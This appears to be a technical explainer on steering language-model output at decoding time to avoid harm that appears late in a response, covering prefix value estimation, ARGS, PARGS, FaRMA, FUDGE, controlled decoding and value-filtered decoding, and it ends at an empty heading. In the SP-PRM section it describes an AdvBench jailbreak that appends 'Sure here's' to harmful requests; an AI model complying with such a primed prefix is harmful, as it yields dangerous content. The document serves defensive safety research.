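# Estimating future harm from partial text when steering a language model's output

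## What it means to score an unfinished response

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the process until it draws a special end marker. Decoding-time steering methods intervene in these draws while the response is being generated, usually to make harmful output less likely, without retraining the model. The base model is the model being steered, with its original probabilities. The prefix is the part of the response generated so far.

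For a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the single draws:

$$p(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1}).$$

A judge, human or automatic, reads the finished response and gives it a full-text score $r$, in the simplest case 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. This score does not break down into scores for individual tokens, and it does not exist until the response is finished. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a report on a filter that reads model output as it streams, gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer has nothing objectionable in its first paragraph but turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

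An operator could score each response after it is finished, but would have to either withhold the text until then or show text that may turn harmful. A steering method cannot wait, because it must choose between candidates for the next token before $r$ exists for any of them. It therefore needs a score for each prefix. This makes two errors possible that cannot occur when judging finished text. The method may interfere with a response that would have ended safely (a false intervention), or it may react only after harmful text has been shown.

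### Judging the text so far, or forecasting its ending

Some prefix scores check only whether the text written so far is already harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, call this boundary detection and contrast it with forecasting. In their example, the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may well pass it, although most ways of finishing the sentence would be harmful. The distinction predates the work on safety filters. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) drew it for mathematics problems in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, where one score rates whether the steps so far are correct and another rates the chance that the final answer will be correct.

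The forecasting score has an exact definition. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value of a prefix as the probability that the response ends safely if the base model writes the rest:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid x,y_{1:t}\,]=P(r=1\mid x,y_{1:t}).$$

$V_0$ is the chance of a safe ending before the first token, and $V_T$ equals $r$. Some authors use the risk, $1-V_t$, instead. The value depends on the base model named in the definition, because the same text can have a higher value when a cautious model continues it than when a careless one does.

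The value obeys a simple rule. From a given prefix, the response can go on with any of many next tokens. The chance of a safe ending is therefore the chance of drawing each token times the chance of a safe ending after it, added up over all of them. The latter chance is just the value one step later, so

$$V_t=\sum_{y_{t+1}}p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,V_{t+1}.$$

Suppose the base model has two plausible next tokens. It draws the first with probability 0.8, which leads to a value of 0.95, and the second with probability 0.2, which leads to a value of 0.7. The current value is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.9. Under the base model the value is a martingale, which means that it may change with each token but its expected next value always equals its current one. A score of the text so far, by contrast, can only move towards "unsafe", because later tokens can't remove harm that has already been written.

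Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, treat the rule as a Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition of reinforcement learning. An estimate of the value may violate this equation, and they judge the estimate by the size of the violation, called the Bellman error.

When harm comes late in a response, the rule determines how far the score falls but not when. If a response starts at 0.95 and ends in harm, its score must fall to 0. It may fall gradually over several paragraphs, which gives a forecaster some evidence to use, or almost all at once in a sentence near the end.

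### How well any forecast can do

Take any predictor $f$ that assigns a number to a prefix, and compare that number with the eventual score $r$. Given the prefix, $r$ is a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability $V_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(r-f)^2\mid x,y_{1:t}]=V_t(1-V_t)+(V_t-f)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $f$, and the second is zero when $f$ equals the value. The value is therefore the best possible predictor, but it still has a mean squared error equal to the average of $V_t(1-V_t)$ over prefixes. This minimum error is 0.25 at a value of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99.

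Many recent safety predictors read the base model's internal activations instead of its text, but this does not lower the floor. The model computes those activations from the prompt and the prefix, so they contain no information about draws that have not happened yet. More text can lower the floor. By the averaging rule, one more token reduces it on average by exactly the variance of the next value. In the two-token example that variance is 0.01, so the floor drops from 0.09 to 0.08 on average. A stretch of boilerplate that leaves the value unchanged does not lower the floor, however long it is.

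The floor also depends on tokens being sampled at random. If the software always chose the most probable token, the prefix would determine the rest of the response, every value would be 0 or 1, and the floor would be zero. Forecasting might still be hard in practice, but any error would then come entirely from the predictor.

### Three kinds of late harm

The two terms of that formula distinguish between cases that look the same to a reader. In each case, the early text is harmless and the harm appears only later.

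Sometimes a prefix implies harm before anything objectionable has appeared, as with the bomb sentence. The value is already low at that point, so an accurate estimate provides a warning in time, while boundary detection misses such cases by design.

In other cases the harm is still undecided. If the value is 0.9 and this response is the one in ten that ends in harm, an estimate of 0.9 was still correct when the predictor made it. Kavumba and colleagues build this into their training data by giving a low risk score to any prefix whose continuations are usually benign, even if the response it came from ended badly. Blocking every prefix with a value of 0.9 would cause nine false interventions for each harmful response stopped.

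The remaining possibility is that the prefix implies harm and the estimator misses it. With a true value of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73, of which only the 0.09 was unavoidable. Training data is a likely cause. According to *HaloGuard 2.0*, nearly every harmful response in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a filter can score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. A predictor trained on such data has seen few responses that turn harmful gradually. An estimate can also fail by lagging behind the text. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct an estimator that returns the exact value of the prefix one token earlier. In their example the estimate is never off by more than a factor of two, yet it is useless for choosing the next token because every candidate gets the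 same score.

When a response turns harmful after a reassuring score, that response alone cannot show whether the harm was still undecided or the scorer missed it. Telling these apart takes many continuations of the same prefix. For the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Sing Team at Ant Group had the model Ling-3.0-flash continue 500 prefixes eight times each. All the prefixes were labelled safe, but 350 came from examples of unsafe origin. A separate judge model found only 12% of the continuations unsafe. Even if all of those came from the 350, the rate there would be about 17%. So for this base model, the safe openings did not imply most of the original harm. However, the original responses may not have come from Ling-3.0-flash, so part of the gap may exist because this model produces harmful text less often than their source did.

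### Estimating the value by sampling

Continuations of this sort are called rollouts: the base model finishes the response from a given prefix, a judge scores the result, and the share of safe endings among $M$ rollouts serves as the estimate of $V_t$. The estimate is right on average, provided the rollouts come from the base model and the judge is sound. It is also noisy. Its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is

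$$\sqrt{V_t(1-V_t)/M}.$$

With eight rollouts and a true value of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.11. The estimate can only move in steps of one eighth, and in 43% of cases all eight rollouts end safely, so the prefix looks harmless. Comparisons between prefixes are even noisier. If one candidate has a value of 0.9 and another 0.8, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.18, nearly twice the difference itself. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of rollouts, so estimating a value of 0.9 to within 0.01 takes about 900 rollouts per prefix.

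Running rollouts at every token would take a lot of compute, so most methods train a predictor beforehand on rollouts or finished responses. Kavumba and colleagues draw sixteen rollouts per training prefix, four from each of four models, and average the judge's scores. The choice of models affects the result. In a test on unsafe responses, a filter trained on rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone reacted by the end of the first unsafe sentence 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.9% for one trained on rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B alone.

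Labeling every prefix of a response with that response's own outcome takes less compute, since each prefix in effect gets one rollout. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful response. Yu and colleagues prove that the predictor with the smallest squared error on such labels returns, for each prefix, the fraction of training responses beginning with it that turned out well. In principle, this answers the objection, because "The" also opens many safe responses and the labels average out. But if the dataset is skewed, for example because half its responses are harmful, the fraction reflects the dataset and is a poor guide to the base model. The objection therefore applies more strongly to safety collections than to responses sampled fresh from the model.

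### The distribution that steering aims at

The value is more than a forecast. It also gives the correct next-token probabilities for a steered model, once it is clear what the steering should achieve. A common answer, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply to a wide range of tasks, is a target distribution: the base model's distribution over finished responses, reweighted by the full-text score. For a safe/unsafe score it reads

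$$\pi^*(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid x)\,r(x,y_{1:T})}{V_0}.$$

Unsafe responses get probability zero, and safe ones keep their relative probabilities. The divisor is the total probability of all safe responses, which is why it equals $V_0$. Computing it directly would require summing over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of length 100.

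Sampling from this distribution one token at a time requires information about the future, because a token's probability under the target depends on how the responses that contain it end. The value supplies that information. Under the target a prefix has probability $p(y_{1:t}\mid x)V_t/V_0$, and dividing the expression for one prefix by the expression for the prefix before it leaves

$$\pi^*(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})=p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,\frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t}.$$

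The averaging rule ensures these probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.84 and 0.16. Softer targets make unsafe responses rarer without forbidding them. For example, if safe responses have a weight of $e^{\lambda}$ and unsafe ones a weight of 1, the prefix score is the expected weight, $V_te^{\lambda}+1-V_t$.

Steering would be nearly solved if exact values were available, but Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing them is typically intractable. Every practical method therefore relies on estimates, and methods use them differently.

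### Bias and variance

Bias and variance have different meanings for an estimate of the value than for a method that produces text. An estimate's bias is the gap between its average and the true value, and its variance is its spread around that average when someone repeats the sampling or training. An estimate from $M$ base-model rollouts has no bias and a variance of $V_t(1-V_t)/M$. A trained predictor returns the same number each time for the same prefix, which can make it look more reliable than it is. Its errors come from a model class too limited to express the value, imperfect optimisation and finite data, and querying it repeatedly does not average them out.

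For a sampling method, bias is the gap between the target distribution and the distribution of the method's outputs averaged over many runs. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures bias by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of responses. Variance is how much the results differ from run to run. If a method returns ten copies of a single draft in each run, its outputs may match the target distribution on average over many runs, even though no single run represents that distribution well.

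A sampler can be biased even when its value estimates are unbiased. For example, suppose two next tokens each have a base probability of 0.5, and one has a value of 1 while the other, riskier token has a value of 0.5. The target gives the riskier token a probability of one third. If the first value is known and the second is estimated from a single rollout, the estimate is 1 or 0 with equal chance, which is correct on average. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the method picks the riskier token half the time when the estimate is 1 and never when it is 0, which averages to one quarter. With two rollouts, the average is 0.29. Zhao and colleagues describe the same effect for methods that keep several weighted drafts. Their estimate of the divisor $V_0$ is unbiased however poor the prefix scores are, but averages that use rescaled weights are biased.

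## Scoring partial text with a reward model built for whole responses: ARGS

Many developers already have a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. They train these models mainly to fine-tune chatbots. The easiest way to score a prefix is to give the reward model an unfinished response instead. *ARGS*, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), uses scores obtained this way to steer a language model's output.

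### One step of the method

At each position, ARGS takes the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most probable, typically ten. It appends each one to the prefix and runs the reward model on each of the extended texts. A candidate $v$ then gets the score

$$s(v)=\log p(v\mid x,y_{1:t})+w\,r(x,y_{1:t},v),$$

where $w$ is a weight chosen by the operator. The greedy version appends the candidate with the highest score and moves on to the next position. With $w=0$ it simply picks the base model's favourite token.

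Suppose $w$ is 1.5, and one token has probability 0.6 and reward 1.0 while another has probability 0.3 and reward 1.6. Their scores are −0.51 + 1.5 = 0.99 and −1.20 + 2.4 = 1.20, so ARGS picks the less probable token. At this weight, a token half as probable as another needs a reward about 0.46 higher to match its score, and a token a tenth as probable needs a reward about 1.54 higher. A second version of ARGS draws a candidate at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s(v)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how often it picks lower-scoring candidates.

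The rule is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents it as the general form of token-level steering, where methods differ mainly in how they define the prefix score. *CARE* (2025) gets the score from a guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text. Newer work also uses ARGS as a baseline, including the safety tests in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) and the comparison by Einbinder and colleagues.

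### The original results

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers had marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses and trained a reward model that picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. Greedy ARGS raised the average reward about 20% over ordinary greedy decoding, from 5.73 to 6.87. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated the ARGS response as better than or equal to the greedy decoding response in 64.33% of cases, but it did so in only 54.33% of cases when the comparison was with random sampling from the top 40 tokens.

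These results provide little evidence about late harm, because responses ended after at most 128 tokens and the reward model that steered the text also graded it. As Khanov and colleagues increased $w$, the average reward rose and then fell. The same model scored both the prefixes and the finished responses, so a disagreement between two reward models can't explain the drop. Past some point, giving more weight to the model's scores for partial text lowered its scores for the finished text. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward.

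### Why the prefix scores are unconstrained

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of finished responses, a winner $y^w$ and a loser $y^l$, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in reward into a probability that the winner is preferred. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, point out that no unfinished response appears in this loss. Two reward models that agree on all finished responses have exactly the same loss, whatever they return for prefixes. In their extreme example, the model gives 0 to every prefix and the correct reward only at the last token. It would be a perfect reward model by the training criterion, but ARGS would follow the base model until the final token, when any harm is already on the page.

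In practice, reward models trained on finished responses do generalise to unfinished text, so their scores for partial responses are not random. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut both responses of each HH-RLHF pair to the same length and checked whether the reward model scored the opening of the preferred response higher. It did so in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give about 50%. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because five tokens often do not reveal which response will turn out better. A low agreement rate therefore doesn't show by itself that the reward model is bad, but it does show that the scores give ARGS little information early in a response.

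### Retraining on partial responses

The remedy that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 is to train on prefixes directly. They cut the winner and the loser to the same length $i$, count the winner's opening as preferred, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss at many values of $i$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the resulting scores satisfy

$$\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=P(\text{a response starting with }a\text{ beats one starting with }b),$$

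where the probability refers to the preference data. The scores now have a definite meaning, though it is not the value. A response that loses because it is slightly dull counts the same as one that loses because it is dangerous. If responses starting with $a$ win 60% of the time and are catastrophic the other 40%, $a$ still ranks above $b$.

Their method, PARGS, then draws each token with probability proportional to $p(v\mid x,y_{1:t})\,e^{\beta r(x,y_{1:t},v)}$, where $\beta$ plays the role of $w$. Rashid and colleagues prove that this probability is proportional to a ratio of two policies, each of the kind targeted by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard fine-tuning procedure. One policy reweights the base model's prefixes of length $t+1$ by $e^{\beta r}$, and the other reweights its prefixes of length $t$ in the same way. In general these are separate distributions,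 because summing the probabilities of the longer prefixes over their last token does not give the probabilities of the shorter ones.

The consequence for whole responses follows from multiplying the draws together. Let $Z_t$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ one token after the prefix $y_{1:t}$, taken over the base model's next-token probabilities. Then

$$\pi(y_{1:T}\mid x)=\frac{p(y_{1:T}\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(y_{1:T})}}{Z_0}\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{e^{\beta r(y_{1:t})}}{Z_t}.$$

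The part before the product sign is the target distribution for a graded reward. The product distorts that distribution unless the weights $e^{\beta r}$ obey the same averaging rule as exact values, which makes every factor 1. A prefix whose score is higher than its continuations justify contributes a factor above 1, so a response with an overrated opening is generated more often than it should be. The factors multiply along the response, which is one way errors can grow with length. Rashid and colleagues accept the distortion to keep the method workable, because exact token probabilities are impractical to compute.

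In the summarisation test with GPT2-large, a separate reward model gave ARGS an average reward of 1.57 and PARGS 2.36. On dialogue, their scores of −0.97 and −0.88 were too close to separate, with standard errors of about 0.19. Drawing ten complete responses and keeping the best scored much higher on the same dialogues, at 0.17. In English-German translation, greedy ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, and greedy PARGS raised it to 33.2, but the standard errors were around 3.5.

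Later tests give the retraining less support. In the same group's 2025 summarisation experiment with a Llama model, ARGS scored 1.46 and PARGS 1.56, a difference well within the noise. In a grammar-correction test in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation* (2026), both scored slightly below the unsteered model (2.98 and 2.96 against 3.02).

### A process reward model with two objectives

Xie and colleagues also train on prefixes, but they start from a property they call score consistency, which requires that if one finished response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They argue that if a reward model has this property, always choosing the highest-scoring next token produces the response it scores highest.

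This ideal is hard to reach because harm can appear late in a response. Suppose the best and worst responses both start with A, and a middling response starts with B. The best response beats the middling one, so A must score at least as high as B. The middling response beats the worst, so B must score at least as high as A. A and B must therefore tie, and a search can't use the scores to choose between them. The same thing happens whenever the possible endings of two openings overlap in quality like this, so perfectly consistent scores can't guide steering in these cases.

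In practice, Xie and colleagues only push the reward model towards consistency, by training it on randomly truncated pairs. This training alone made the generated text worse. Asked for scrambled eggs with tomatoes, a model steered this way produced fragments such as "Stir stir stir." They therefore added a second objective, preference consistency, under which the scores for partial text should also match human judgement. They use a larger reward model as the reference. If it scores the losing response's opening above the winner's, they drop the pair at that length. Otherwise, they weight the pair by $1/H$, where $H$ is the entropy (uncertainty) of the reference model's judgement. A score gap of 0 gives a weight of about 1.4, and a gap of 3 gives about 5.2.

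The filter keeps the text fluent but probably makes late harm harder to detect. If a losing response starts well and turns dangerous later, the reference model may prefer its opening, and training then discards that opening. Little is lost if the opening contains no warning, but if it contains one that the reference model missed, the new model never learns it.

The authors call the complete method SP-PRM (a process reward model scores steps or partial text, an outcome reward model the finished response). After training, agreement with the eventual preference was above 55% at 5 tokens and reached about 65% at 50. They plugged the new scorer into ARGS and tested it on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with the words "Sure here's" added to provoke compliance, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

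| Test | Base model | Unsteered | ARGS | ARGS with SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attacks that succeed (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4 | 52.1 | 50.3 |
| AdvBench, attacks that succeed (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | 48.6 | 44.2 | 42.8 |
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.0 | 45.5 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K, correct answers (%) | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 | 55.0 | 61.0 |

The repair made little difference to the attacks, and most of those that worked on the unsteered model still got through. On mathematics, where an early step can look fine and still lead to a wrong answer, plain ARGS clearly made results worse. SP-PRM recovered most of that loss but did not improve on the unsteered model.

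### One call per token, and a best-case score

ARGS is also slow because it runs the reward model once per candidate token. Khanov and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.9 times with ten candidates, but their reward models were much smaller than the base model. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model as large as the base model, and existing methods of this type took 19.4 seconds per summary. With their own reward model, FaRMA, each summary took 2.99 seconds. FaRMA processes the prefix once and returns a score for every possible next token, much as a language model returns a probability for each. ARGS made about 597 reward model calls per summary, compared with 53 for FaRMA.

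FaRMA's training alternates between two losses. One is the Bradley-Terry loss on finished pairs. The other pulls the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions:

$$V(y_{1:t})=\max_{y_{t+1}}V(y_{1:t+1}).$$

Applying this equation repeatedly makes a prefix's score equal to the reward of the best finished response that can follow it. Computing the maximum takes one pass through the network, whereas an ordinary reward model would need one pass per vocabulary token.

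On summaries, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, against 1.46 for ARGS and 0.98 without steering. On dialogue it reached 1.80 against 1.41, but that gap could be due to chance, since there were only 50 samples and the standard errors were 0.18. It also scored higher on grammar correction in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, with 3.53 against 3.02 for the unsteered model. These figures are all average rewards, which can rise even if a few responses become much worse.

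### Best case against expected value

FaRMA's equation uses a maximum where the rule for exact values uses an average. Rashid and colleagues defend the change with an example. After opening A, the base model writes a response with reward 6 half the time and one with reward −6 the other half. After opening B, it always writes a response with reward 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so a method that uses expected value picks B and can never reach the best response. The best-case scores are 6 and 4, which favour A. They argue that steering is meant to improve on the base model, so an opening that can lead to a good response should not be marked down because the base model often continues it badly.

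If reward −6 means a dangerous answer, the same example is an argument against the best-case score, because A would keep its score of 6 even if the base model completed it with a dangerous answer 99 times in 100. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states that when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it, the optimal prefix score is the expected final score under whatever process writes the rest. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also rates partial solutions by expected value.

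The two scores differ because the expected value, as defined for the base model, assumes that steering stops here, while the best-case score assumes that it continues and never fails. In the example, A is the better choice only if later steering avoids the bad ending more than five times in six. At exactly five in six, the average reward from A is 4, the same as from B.

The target distribution lies between the two. For a target that weights finished responses by $e^{wr}$, the exact prefix score to use in the ARGS formula is

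$$\frac{1}{w}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{wr}\mid x,y_{1:t}\big].$$

For small $w$ this is close to the expected reward, and for large $w$ it approaches the best reward among endings the base model can produce. A and B tie at $w \approx 0.34$. Above that, the target favours A. This is safe for an exact sampler, because the same weights then steer it away from the bad ending, but a real decoder has to find the good ending with imperfect scores.

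With a plain safe/unsafe score, the best-case value detects harm that has already appeared instead of forecasting it, which makes it equivalent to boundary detection. Almost any harmless prefix has some safe ending, however improbable, so its best-case value is 1. Even "To build a bomb, first you must" could continue with "know that I won't help with this". The value drops to 0 only once the text contains harm. FaRMA is less extreme in practice because it learns graded rewards and its decoding rule includes the base model's probability for the next token. But that probability doesn't account for how the response is likely to end.

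### What greedy choice adds to the errors

When a method picks the candidate with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if the scorer has no average bias. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and equally probable, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest score is then on average 1.54$\sigma$ too high, because the method has selected the largest error. With 40 candidates, the excess is 2.16$\sigma$. In ARGS, the base model's probabilities limit this effect, but a larger $w$ weakens that limit, which may help explain why the reward fell at high weights. FaRMA also takes a maximum during training, so its training targets can have the same upward bias.

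The damage is worse when the candidates' true values differ. Suppose that each of ten tokens has a base probability of 0.1. Nine have a true value of 0.9, correctly estimated, and the tenth has a true value of 0.3 but an estimate of 0.95. A sampler that draws in proportion to probability times estimate picks the bad token 10.5% of the time, compared with 3.6% if it used the true values. Greedy ARGS picks it every time, and running it again on the same prompt produces the same scores and therefore the same choice.

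ARGS keeps no alternative drafts and never deletes a token it has appended, so a low score later on can only influence the tokens that follow. Sometimes that is enough, because a response that has started badly can still turn into a refusal. But this requires a token that leads to a refusal to be among the $k$ candidates. For example, if the text has reached the third step of a synthesis and the next word is the name of a reagent, all ten of the base model's most likely tokens may be reagents, and ARGS will append the one with the best score.

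## Predicting the safety of the finished response: controlled decoding and value-filtered decoding

ARGS scores prefixes with a reward model that was not trained on prefixes. A more direct approach is to train a predictor on unfinished text to estimate how the finished response will turn out.

### Giving every prefix the label of its ending

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, described a simple way to do this. They take a finished text with a yes/no label, such as formal or informal, cut it after every token, and give each prefix the label of the whole text. They then train a classifier to predict the label from the prefix. During generation, the method multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the classifier's estimate for the extended prefix and rescales the results:

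$$P(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t},a)\propto p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,P(a\mid x,y_{1:t+1}),$$

where $a$ is the property. The formula is Bayes' rule. If $a$ means "the response is safe", the last factor is the value, and an exact classifier would make FUDGE sample from the target distribution.

One test of FUDGE used a property that appears late in the text. GPT-2 had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a ten-syllable line that had the right metre, rhymed, and ended a sentence. The unsteered model failed on all 154 couplets, a fine-tuned version succeeded on 21%, and FUDGE succeeded on 44%. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear". With three syllables left, FUDGE chose "pretty", which left one syllable for "clear". But the rhyme classifier was given the number of syllables left before the rhyme, and a safety predictor can't be given the number of tokens left before the harm.

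*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from yes/no labels to any reward. Its predictor is trained to minimise the squared difference between its output for each prefix and the reward of the finished response. The paper proves that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the loss for exact values, provided the base model generated the responses.

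A second training method, CD-Q, uses the averaging rule to set training targets. The target for each prefix is the average of the predictor's own outputs one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only the finished response has the real reward as its target. CD-Q can therefore learn from responses that another model wrote. When the reward was response length, its predictions were much less noisy than those of the FUDGE version. A likely drawback for predicting late harm is that information about the ending reaches earlier prefixes only through the predictor's own estimates, so an error near the end can spread to those prefixes.

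Neither predictor improved helpfulness and harmlessness much when it steered single tokens. Sampling several blocks of up to 32 tokens and keeping the one with the best prefix score worked substantially better, but sampling complete responses and keeping the best one worked better still. Weak predictors may be part of the reason. On pairs of finished responses from HH-RLHF, both predictors picked the preferred one about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that had supplied their training labels. These responses were complete, so unknown future text did not cause the loss of accuracy.

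### What exponential reweighting gets wrong

To steer single tokens, controlled decoding draws each one with probability proportional to

$$p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,e^{\lambda V_{t+1}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is the best trade-off for a single token between raising the expected value and staying close to the base model. They measure closeness by KL divergence, the average log-ratio of steered to base probabilities.

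Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *$Q\sharp$* that making the best choice for each token does not give the best trade-off for the whole response. With a safe/unsafe score, the best trade-off for the whole response requires the expected weight used in the softer targets, $V_te^{\lambda}+1-V_t$, whereas controlled decoding uses the exponential of the expected score.

The difference can be large. With $\lambda=5$ and two tokens of equal base probability whose values are 0.9 and 0.5, the correct weights favour the safer token by a factor of 1.8, but exponential reweighting favours it by 7.4. If the values are 0.1 and 0.01, the correct factor is 6.4 and exponential reweighting gives only 1.6. Exponential reweighting therefore favours safer tokens too strongly while the response is likely to end safely and too weakly once it is heading for harm (at this $\lambda$, the changeover is at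 a value of about 0.19). This is a problem for late harm, because when most continuations are already harmful, a token that raises the chance of a safe ending from 1% to 10% should be strongly favoured.

The correction does not always matter. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues' method was more accurate than controlled decoding and stayed closer to the base model, but the two methods performed about equally well on an artificial path-finding task.

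### Steered text differs from the training text

A predictor trained on base-model responses can be accurate on those responses but inaccurate on the text that steering produces. Zhou and colleagues address this by generating the opening of each training response with the steered model, switching to the base model at a random point, and recording the final reward. The labels still give the reward when the base model finishes the response, but the openings are now similar to those the predictor will score in use.

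*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the steered model write the whole response. The method draws four responses per prompt, trains the predictor, steers with it, and repeats this on the steered responses. In multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 rated the resulting response above the base model's in 77.52% of comparisons. The second-round predictor no longer estimates the value defined for the base model, because its labels assume that steering continues. A dangerous opening can get a high score because steering usually makes the rest of the response safe, and that score becomes misleading if an operator later weakens the steering.

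### Value-filtered decoding

Reweighting changes the probabilities at nearly every step, even in responses that would have ended safely anyway. In value-filtered decoding, published in May 2026, Einbinder and colleagues replace it with a threshold $c$. The method removes every token that would take the value below $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

$$\pi_c(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})=\frac{p(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{1:t})\,\mathbf{1}\{V_{t+1}\ge c\}}{Z_c},$$

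where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c$ is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Among all distributions that never pick a token below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

For the two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and values 0.95 and 0.7, a filter with threshold $c=0.6$ keeps both, while one with $c=0.8$ removes the second. A filter with a low threshold therefore leaves most responses unchanged.

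Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, filtering never lowers the probability of a safe ending, because removing the lowest-value tokens at each step cannot lower the average value. They also prove that after any token the filter accepts, the filtered response ends safely with probability at least $c$.

### Why exact values never lead to a dead end

The filter would have no token to accept if every possible next token had a value below $c$. Einbinder and colleagues assume that this does not happen, but the assumption is unnecessary for a prompt whose own value is at least $c$. By the averaging rule, the current value $V_t$ is the average of the next values, so if they were all below $c$, $V_t$ would be too, contradicting $V_t\ge c$. At least one token therefore passes. Because the filter accepts only tokens with values of at least $c$, the same argument applies at every later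 step until the response ends.

This gives a stronger result than the safety floor. At the end of the response, the value equals the full-text score, which is 0 or 1, and a score of 0 cannot pass any threshold above 0. With exact values, every filtered response to such a prompt would end safely, even with $c=0.01$. The threshold would only determine how close the text could come to harm before the filter acted. A very low threshold might produce odd responses that nearly give a dangerous instruction and then abruptly avoid it.

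If the prompt's value is below $c$, the filter can reject every first token even with exact values, for example when all first tokens have the same low value. Once a token has passed, only estimation error can make the filter reject every next token. With $c = 0.5$, for example, an estimator might give 0.55 to the current prefix and 0.48 to every extension of it. Exact values can't do this because they obey the averaging rule, but a trained predictor's estimates may not.

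### The bound on false interventions

A low threshold disturbs few safe responses. Suppose 900 of 1,000 base-model responses to a prompt end safely, and $c=0.5$. All 100 unsafe responses fall below the threshold at some point, because their value ends at 0. When a response first falls below 0.5, its chance of ending safely is less than half, so among the responses that fall below, the safe ones are not expected to outnumber the 100 unsafe ones. The filter therefore disturbs at most about 100 of the 900 safe responses, or 11%.

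For any prompt with value $V_0$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(V_t<c\text{ at some point}\mid r=1)\le\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-V_0}{V_0}.$$

Einbinder and colleagues derive this bound by applying Ville's inequality, which limits how often a fair game can reach a high level, and averaging the result over prompts. In the example, the bound falls to 4.8% at $c=0.3$ and rises to 44% at $c=0.8$. For a prompt with a value of 0.5 and the same threshold, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

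### The probe that replaces the exact value

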